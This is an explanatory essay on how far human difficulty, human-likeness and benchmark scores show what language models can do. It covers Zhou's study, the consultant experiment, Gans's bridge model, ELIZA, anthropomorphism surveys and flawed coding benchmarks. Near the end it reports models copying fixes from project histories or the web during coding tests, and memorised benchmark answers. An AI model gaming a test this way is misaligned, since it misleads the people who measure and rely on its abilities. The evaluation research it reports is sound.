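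The agreement between human difficulty and model errors did not improve as models grew, and it was lower in models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Apart from the easier science questions, where GPT-4 was almost perfect, Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which models made no errors.

Early models often gave no usable answer, which the researchers counted as avoidance. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers took much of its place. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users got little warning that a question was beyond the model. Moros-Daval, one of the researchers, describes work on making a model reply "I don't know" whenever its estimated confidence is below a threshold such as 80%, which works only if the estimate is accurate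 (*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, 2025).

In a second survey, people marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They rarely marked wrong answers as correct on easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. On the other questions, they made this mistake too often for any range of difficulty to count as safe, and knowing that a question was hard did not make them reject more answers. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers, which may include correct answers they rejected. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

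### Why another experiment found no link

Dreyfuss and Raux found no correlation between human difficulty and ChatGPT 3.5's success on school maths problems. Both results can be right because the questions were so different, though neither study tests this explanation. Zhou and colleagues' addition problems used numbers with one to 100 digits, a far wider range than school maths. Their measures of difficulty also partly capture what makes a task hard for a model. A sum with more carries gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and a city that few people have heard of probably appears less often in training text. A school maths problem can be hard for people because they have forgotten a formula, which may not be an obstacle for a model.

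Newer studies mostly find a modest correlation between what humans and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee, a word game. The correlation between how hard words were for humans and whether models missed them ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on code deliberately made hard to read. Correlations with human accuracy were 0.30 to 0.47 for models trained to reason in steps, but close to zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation.

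Models are not much better at judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard students found test questions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results.

### What reasoning models changed

The models Zhou and colleagues tested did not use the long written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) measured how much this reasoning matters on 339 maths problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, which have error rates from hundreds of thousands of candidates.

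| Model | Solved with little or no reasoning | Solved with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4% | 99.4% |

Weak models without reasoning failed almost everywhere, so a user could learn little about them from human difficulty. The error rates of weak models with reasoning, and of frontier models without it, rose almost in step with the candidates'. Frontier models with reasoning made few errors at any level, and their error rate rose by less than four points for every ten-point rise in the candidates'.

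Reasoning did not remove mistakes on easier problems and sometimes caused them. Park and colleagues looked at 204 problems that fewer than 60% of candidates got wrong. In three families of open models, between 2.0% and 5.4% of these were ones that the model usually solved without reasoning but usually failed with it.

Models with similar scores could also differ in where reasoning helped. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems on which a model did worse than the candidates, and compared how much reasoning reduced that share on hard and easy problems. The reduction was 24.3 percentage points larger on hard problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 4 points larger on easy ones for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. A user who knew only that the two models had comparable overall accuracy would miss this difference.

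### Consultants with GPT-4

This unevenness does the most damage when a task the model does badly looks like one it does well. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

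On 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders rated the quality of their work more than 40% higher. The researchers also chose a business problem outside the frontier, which required consultants to combine figures with interview notes. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

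The consultants were highly trained, and most of them could solve this kind of problem, which is part of their job, without help. But the researchers picked the task because GPT-4 handled it badly. The 19-point gap therefore shows how much harm misjudging a task can do, but not how often consultants misjudge tasks in ordinary work.

### A bridge with uneven spans

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses economic theory to work out when someone should rely on an AI tool with uneven abilities. It places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and its average over the gap is one-sixth of the gap's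 length. Users may know how good the tool is on average, but they can't see where the known points are.

Gans compares the tool to a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of only six, they should stay off the bridge, even though the five-metre average makes it look safe. Similarly, a user's tasks fall into large gaps more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest.

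If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but a user's task falls into a gap that averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ). Users who don't know where the gaps are should use the tool only if they can tolerate at least that much error. Knowing where the gaps are would let them benefit from a much weaker tool, because they could use it on the safe stretches and do the rest another way.

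Suppose the bridge's supports become twice as dense. The spans shrink to one and four metres, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. A tool that improves in this way is better everywhere, but its failures are no easier to locate. Someone who can't tell where it will fail gains nothing from the improvement if the tool is still too unreliable for them to use. Gans also shows that learning where a tool works is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

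The relative unevenness stays the same because Gans assumes that new knowledge arrives at random. The bridge would become more even if developers worked on the largest gaps first, and might become less even if they trained mostly on what they can grade. Enough improvement also solves the walker's problem even if the relative unevenness doesn't change. After one doubling, the average span the walker experiences is 3.4 metres, well within their limit of six.

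### Does the unevenness shrink as models improve?

On a fixed set of tasks, the unevenness often shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro missed only about two of the 339 questions on the Korean exam, so hardly any unevenness remains there. Margondai and colleagues note that people's lead has narrowed on one benchmark after another. On GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later systems have scored substantially higher.

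They also count unfamiliar puzzles among the areas where people keep a real advantage, but the evidence for that claim has weakened quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles designed to be new to the solver, the best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation had reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

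Time horizons support Gans's picture better. The 50% horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from four minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues found that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon stayed at about 0.2 over the same period. The Mythos figure is at the edge of what the test can measure, so the latest ratio is uncertain. If it holds, Mythos succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks up to about three hours long.

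Whether models surprise users less often therefore depends partly on whether users keep giving them the same work. Someone who gave each new model the same four-minute jobs would by now see very few failures, but someone who moved from those to 16-hour jobs as the models improved would still see about half the jobs fail.

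## Does treating a model like a person make us overrate or underrate it?

It can do either. Fluent text looks like the work of a mind, so people may credit a model with understanding that it hasn't shown. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. But people can also judge a model by human standards without good reason, and so miss an ability that takes a non-human form. Some philosophers call this anthropocentric bias.

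### ELIZA

People saw minds in computer programs long before language models existed. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* describes as the first chatbot. Users typed sentences, and the program replied like a psychotherapist.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how little this took. The program looks for keywords in the user's sentence. Each keyword comes with templates for splitting the sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from them. Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me". One template matches "you" followed later by "me" and isolates the words between them. The corresponding rule swaps the pronouns and adds a stock opening, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule works with any other verb in place of "hate". When the program finds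 no keyword, it prints a generic remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because therapists can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If someone tells a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and he replies "Tell me about boats", they assume he has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made similar assumptions, supplying the knowledge and insight themselves, and some were very hard to convince that the program wasn't human. Weizenbaum also expected that users would explain away odd replies until the excuses became too strained, and then decide that their partner was not so smart after all.

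Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, thought that explaining how such a program worked would destroy its magic, because readers would think they could have written it themselves. An explanation can't have that effect for a large language model, since nobody wrote its abilities down as rules. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with modern models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may simply strengthen the illusion.

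### Why people see a mind

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo argued in *On seeing human* (2007) that people are more likely to see something as human when their knowledge of humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and predict its behaviour, and when they lack company.

Chatbots bring to mind what we know about people because they use language, which until recently came almost entirely from people. They also answer the question asked and refer to themselves as "I". Freire and colleagues call this effect "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They add that grammar may contribute, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the grammatical position of a speaker.

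Chatbots also give people a reason to want to predict them better, because they can answer the same question differently on different days and users can't see why. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which a stronger wish to predict and control something led people to anthropomorphise it more. One way the researchers strengthened this wish was to make the thing seem unpredictable. If the same holds for chatbots, strange mistakes could make people more likely to explain their behaviour in human terms.

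The evidence on loneliness is less direct. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 US adults. People who often used companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious, while use of ordinary chatbots made no clear difference. This may be because lonely people are more inclined to see a mind in a chatbot, as the theory predicts, but the survey asked about app use rather than loneliness. Using a companion app might also lead people to believe that chatbots are more conscious.

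### Parrots and actors

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Lin explains that the phrase stood for a broad critique of the size of models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text that sounds human. The critique's only claim about understanding was that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning.

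On this view, a model can write a convincing sentence about a drug dose because many similar sentences exist, and the reader supplies the meaning, much as ELIZA's users did. That would explain why a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one, and it is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence of understanding. But it doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. Lin objects to people using the phrase as a complete account of what models are, because a model's training doesn't determine what a system built around it can do.

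Murray Shanahan and colleagues instead describe a model as playing a role. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes this account as a way to keep everyday psychological words while being more precise about what they refer to. On this account, if a chatbot produces a sentence about fearing shutdown, the fear belongs to a character the model is playing in response to the conversation. In another conversation, it might play a calm or cheerful character.

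In 2022, for example, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss its emotions, morality and self-awareness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts that Google rejected the claim. On the role-play account, those conversations showed that LaMDA could produce a character that seemed sentient, which is a real ability but not the same as having feelings.

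The parrot account gives reasons not to infer understanding from a model's words, and the role-play account gives reasons not to infer lasting intentions. For instance, one deceptive reply in a test may depend on the prompt, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model is deceitful. But if the model has tools, its actions have effects even when it is playing a part, so whether it really understands is a separate question from whether a risk depends on that understanding.

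### What people believe about chatbots

Most people attribute some kind of mind to a chatbot when asked in a survey. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as at least somewhat humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious.

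The wording of the question makes a big difference. In their US survey, Colombatto and colleagues used a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). Although 57% of participants chose a number above 1, the median was only 6. The two surveys are hard to compare because they also differed in their countries and in whether people had just used a chatbot. Still, either result could be reported as "most people think chatbots are conscious", even though most people in the US survey thought it very unlikely.

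Consciousness also seldom came up when people described the chatbot in their own words. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made it seem human or not human. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% mentioned the speed of its replies, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

### Does a humanlike chatbot get more trust?

Colombatto and colleagues compared people's beliefs about ChatGPT with how often they took its advice. Participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers.

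When ChatGPT's advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of feelings such as happiness or fear took it slightly less often. People who saw it as more conscious said they trusted it more in general but were no more willing to follow its advice, so measuring only stated trust would have given the wrong impression of what they did.

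Switching neither helped nor harmed participants on average, because when two equally accurate advisers disagree on a question with two options, each is right half the time. The study was also correlational, so it doesn't show that seeing a mind in ChatGPT caused anyone to trust it. People may instead call a chatbot intelligent because they expect good answers from it.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, varying response times and an informal, warm style. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and a factual style. People rated the humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but no higher for intelligence or competence.

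Each participant then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. Human features made almost no difference to the number of points entrusted, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. People wrote more to the humanlike version, however. The paper describes the increase in perceived human-likeness as reliable across all six countries, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed small effects in the other three.

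This is evidence that a name and a warm manner don't by themselves make people think a chatbot is more capable. Fluency may still do so, because every version used the same fluent model, which may have led most people to think it intelligent already. The conversations were also brief and about everyday matters, so they are weak evidence about people who seek medical advice or use a chatbot for months. Human features may still affect how people divide work, as in the earlier experiment where more people handed every task to the humanlike "Morgan" than to the "black box".

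### When a failed test misses an ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers watch for models that pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure, but seldom consider that a model can have the ability and still fail. Similarly, a student may know the material but do badly because of nerves.

"Auxiliary oversight" is the mistake of assuming that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the ability being tested. An auxiliary factor is anything else that can cause the failure, such as confusing instructions or too little computing time.

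Their main example comes from grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on nested sentences like this, and people did better. But Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the models' prompts to give them similar preparation, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

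It seems unlikely that the models learned the skill entirely from the examples, since there were only a few and the models' weights did not change. More importantly, the people had received training too. If examples count as teaching, then both the models and the people had been taught, and if they don't, the original comparison was unfair.

It isn't always clear what counts as auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code.

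The argument depends on whether counting is part of the ability or only something the test requires. Millière and Rathkopf say that a factor is auxiliary if it involves parts of the system that don't contribute when the system succeeds. That rule is sensible, but applying it may require looking inside the model. Without some such check, anyone could defend any claim that a model has an ability by blaming its failures on the test. Either way, the failure is a problem for someone who needs work done with a shuffled alphabet.

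### When the right answer comes from an unfamiliar method

The bias takes another form when a model succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks a genuine or general ability if its method differs substantially from the human one, however good its results.

They illustrate this mistake with an imaginary model that adds numbers. Suppose the model has merely memorised answers. A table covering every ordered pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries, and would be no help with five-digit numbers. Now suppose the model has learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length, but isn't the one children learn at school. Someone who says this second model can't really add, because people don't add like that, is making the mistake. The procedure should be judged by whether it gives correct answers to new problems.

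Real models may not fit neatly into either case. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks trained to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. A network could develop a general procedure while still holding memorised answers that interfered with it. It did worse on new problems until further training removed those answers, so its early failures were poor evidence that it had no general procedure.

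If a model solves problems by a different method than a person would, this matters to users because it can fail on different problems. That is a reason to test it on more kinds of problem, but not to ignore the ones it solves.

Human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point for comparison with models. They object to making human details part of the definition of an ability, because then no experiment could show that a model has it. Journal policies sometimes come close to doing this. Lin quotes guidance from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science saying that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He would ask instead which tasks this refers to, and how reliably a given system performs them.

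### Sentences that people found hard too

People can also overestimate how well humans would do on the same test. In 2024 Dentella and colleagues tested people and several language models on sentences the researchers considered simple. They reported that people were right about 90% of the time and that the models did worse. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the test to 120 new participants and found it was harder for people than the earlier result suggested.

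In one item, Cleo kissed Alice and Mary kissed both of them. The question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, but a reader might reasonably assume that somebody kissed her back. Two in five of the items involved kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually return.

Half the participants saw the statements and the question together, and they answered 85.2% correctly. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, so they couldn't reread them, and they answered 73.0% correctly. GPT-4 and Falcon-180B, an open model, scored between the two groups. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered every question correctly.

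Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading is the better comparison, because people normally understand language as it arrives. But the models could consult the whole text while answering, so if people and models should face similar demands, the version with rereading is the closer match. In that version, the original finding holds for GPT-4 and Falcon but not for the newer reasoning models.

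The way researchers collected and marked the answers also made the models look worse. Meta's Llama-2 70B gave more wrong written answers than people did. But when Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", the correct word was more probable on every item. This suggests the model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although that doesn't help a user who sees only the written reply.

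A group of 350 people also judged 840 longer replies from the original study. For 191 replies that the original researchers had marked wrong, at least 80% of the judges said the reply was right. The reverse happened with only 54 replies. One model had replied that the text didn't say whether Molly hugged John, and lost the mark because the expected answer was "no".

### Human language in research papers

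Researchers also describe models in human terms, and do so more often than they used to. Ibrahim and Cheng measured this in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Their software hides a phrase such as "the model" and uses RoBERTa, a small language model, to estimate which pronoun would fit in its place. The score is log[P(he or she) / P(it)], so a score above zero means that "he" or "she" fits better than "it".

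An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. The share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. These figures measure wording rather than belief, since a researcher can write that a model "refuses" a request without thinking it has a will.

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about five assumptions behind such language, each of which can narrow what researchers try.

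| Stage | Assumption | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Process text as bytes, or reason without words |
| Alignment | Models must reason about human values to be safe and helpful | Specify acceptable behaviour for each role |
| Evaluation | Tests should measure models in human-like ways | Design tests around problems specific to models |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements and intentions | Treat outputs as simulations and study the training |
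| Everyday use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Use forms and suggested inputs that show what a system can do |

The assumption about evaluation has the most direct effect on estimates of ability. An exam written for people can show where models' abilities overlap with people's, but it isn't designed to find mistakes that only models make. The assumption about behaviour can mislead in a similar way. A model produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting tokens, but researchers call its confident false statements "hallucinations", which suggests an occasional lapse in something that normally perceives the world.

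Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers rely too much on comparing models to people and should also explore approaches with no human counterpart. They don't want to abolish these comparisons, which they acknowledge helped to produce chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

### When human terms predict behaviour

People also keep using human terms because they often work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict what it will do. A chess player facing a computer does better by assuming that it "wants" to protect its queen than by trying to follow its code, whether or not the computer wants anything.

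Language models learn from human writing, so human habits can be a good guide to their output. On the sentence puzzles, Rakshit and colleagues found that Bard and Gemini, the weakest models, had particular trouble with puzzles about kissing, hugging and greeting, as people did. When they asked GPT-4o to rate how grammatical seven sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60. The correlation rose to 0.89 when they told it to answer as a linguist who studies how language is used. Seven sentences are too few to establish much, but predicting human-like answers would have worked well here.

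Thinking of a model as a person predicts its behaviour less well when the model's difficulty has no human counterpart. In the cipher test described earlier, GPT-4 struggled more with unlikely messages. Someone would have expected this if they thought of GPT-4 as a system that favours probable text, but not if they thought of it as a person who knew the cipher's rule.

Comparing a model with a person is most useful for deciding what to test, and for predicting the model's output where a lot of human writing shows how people respond. Comparing their scores is informative if both had similar instructions, examples and time. Comparing a model with a person is least reliable when people infer one ability from another. A solicitor who writes a clear letter about a contract has almost certainly read the contract, but a model can write an equally clear letter about a contract it has never received.

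## What does a benchmark score tell someone who has never seen the test?

Someone who has never seen the test can learn very little from the score alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A score is better evidence than a few conversations, because every model gets the same questions and nobody can pick out the most striking answers afterwards. But 80% on one test may be less impressive than 20% on another. To interpret a score, a reader has to know what the questions were, how well people did on them, and what rules applied when the model took the test.

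SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. In one problem, Django, a set of tools for building websites, wrongly accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The model receives a description of the fault and the project's code. It has to find the rule for usernames and change the symbol at the end of it. Hidden tests then check the result.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are games. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves.

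In early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of the programming problems and scored around 0.5% on the games. Most people would find the games easier, since members of the public solved them and few people could repair Django.

Even someone who knows the test can't tell from an average score which questions a model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. Used as an estimate of the model's chance of solving a problem, that figure is the same for the easiest problem as for the hardest.

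### Which people took the test?

A comparison with people seems to make a score meaningful, but how impressive the score sounds depends on the comparison. OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which lawyers in much of the United States must pass. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives the score as 75%, compared with an average of 68% for people, which sounds much less dramatic.

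OpenAI didn't explain how it had placed GPT-4's bar exam score at the 90th percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly matched charts from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was about 34 points above the middle February candidate's but only 16 above the middle July candidate's.

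Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is so much lower because it compares GPT-4 only with first-time takers who passed. Suppose 100 people take the exam for the first time and 62 score below GPT-4. If the bottom 30 fail, 32 of the remaining 70 scored below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 46th percentile of those who passed.

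These percentiles are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and his abstract gives the 48th percentile where his table gives the 45th. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers behind the original result reject his conclusion. The dispute over the percentile doesn't depend on any change in the model or its score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but separately questioned how the original researchers had marked the essays.

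A percentile also can't show whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions, and Martínez points out that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text.

When a benchmark compares AI with people, the conditions the people work under can matter as much as who they are. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult medical cases in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and they weren't allowed to use a search engine or consult a colleague, as they would at work. A headline that the system was four times as accurate as doctors would be true of this test, but it would mislead readers about how the two would compare in a hospital.

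"Humans can solve it" is ambiguous too. For nearly every task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games, at least some people found the solution, but only 62% of recorded attempts succeeded. Someone could honestly give the human score as nearly 100% or as 62%.

### Guessing and grouping

On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/m. A model that knows half the answers would therefore be expected to score 62.5% with four options, but about 50% on an open-ended test, where guessing hardly ever works. Real models can often rule out one or two options, so this formula is only a rough guide.

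Test designers can also make a skill look weaker by grouping questions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of these exercises, even though the additions are no harder.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some benchmark questions are marked against a wrong answer in the answer key. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that this is true of 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the collection of academic questions that Vafa and colleagues used in their survey. When leading models score above 90% on such a test, a two-point gap between them may have little to do with ability.

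Programming tests can go wrong in more complicated ways. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that many of these were faulty too. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

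The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model struggled with them. That is about 82 faulty problems out of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If no correct solution could pass those 82, and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of its remaining failures.

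OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", although the description didn't include this requirement. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and fix for the username problem from its identification number alone.

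This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. Still, contamination is a bigger problem when the tests are faulty. If a test rejects ordinary correct solutions, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that solves the problem itself.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had AI agents and engineers examine them. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers' review found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken.

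If so, models can still score above 70%. About 512 tasks were sound, and a model scoring 80.3% passed 587, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. A model may also have guessed what an unclear description meant, or already known the answer.

Models can also look up answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools and has its own model. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in those records or on the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

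The looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the model's score fell by only 14 points without them. The model could evidently solve most of those tasks unaided, so a copied answer doesn't prove that it needed to copy.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect the score more than anything the model's developers changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the model from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

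In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort and recorded the cost:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter score | Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
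|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The model did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper, so a tester with a $20,000 limit could have published the 99.9% result but couldn't have completed any of the standard runs. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

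Both scores are right, but they have different uses. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the fairer way to compare models. The adapter comes closer to measuring capability because it gives the model better conditions. For somebody worried about misuse, the higher score is more relevant.

News reports compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's score was therefore about eight times Sol's on the same harness, but almost thirteen times Sol's in the published comparison.

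Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it did so with the adapter, and ARC Prize calculated the baseline only from people who completed each level. ARC Prize also declined to call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

### When a hard test stops being hard

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, or two or three, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch said the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

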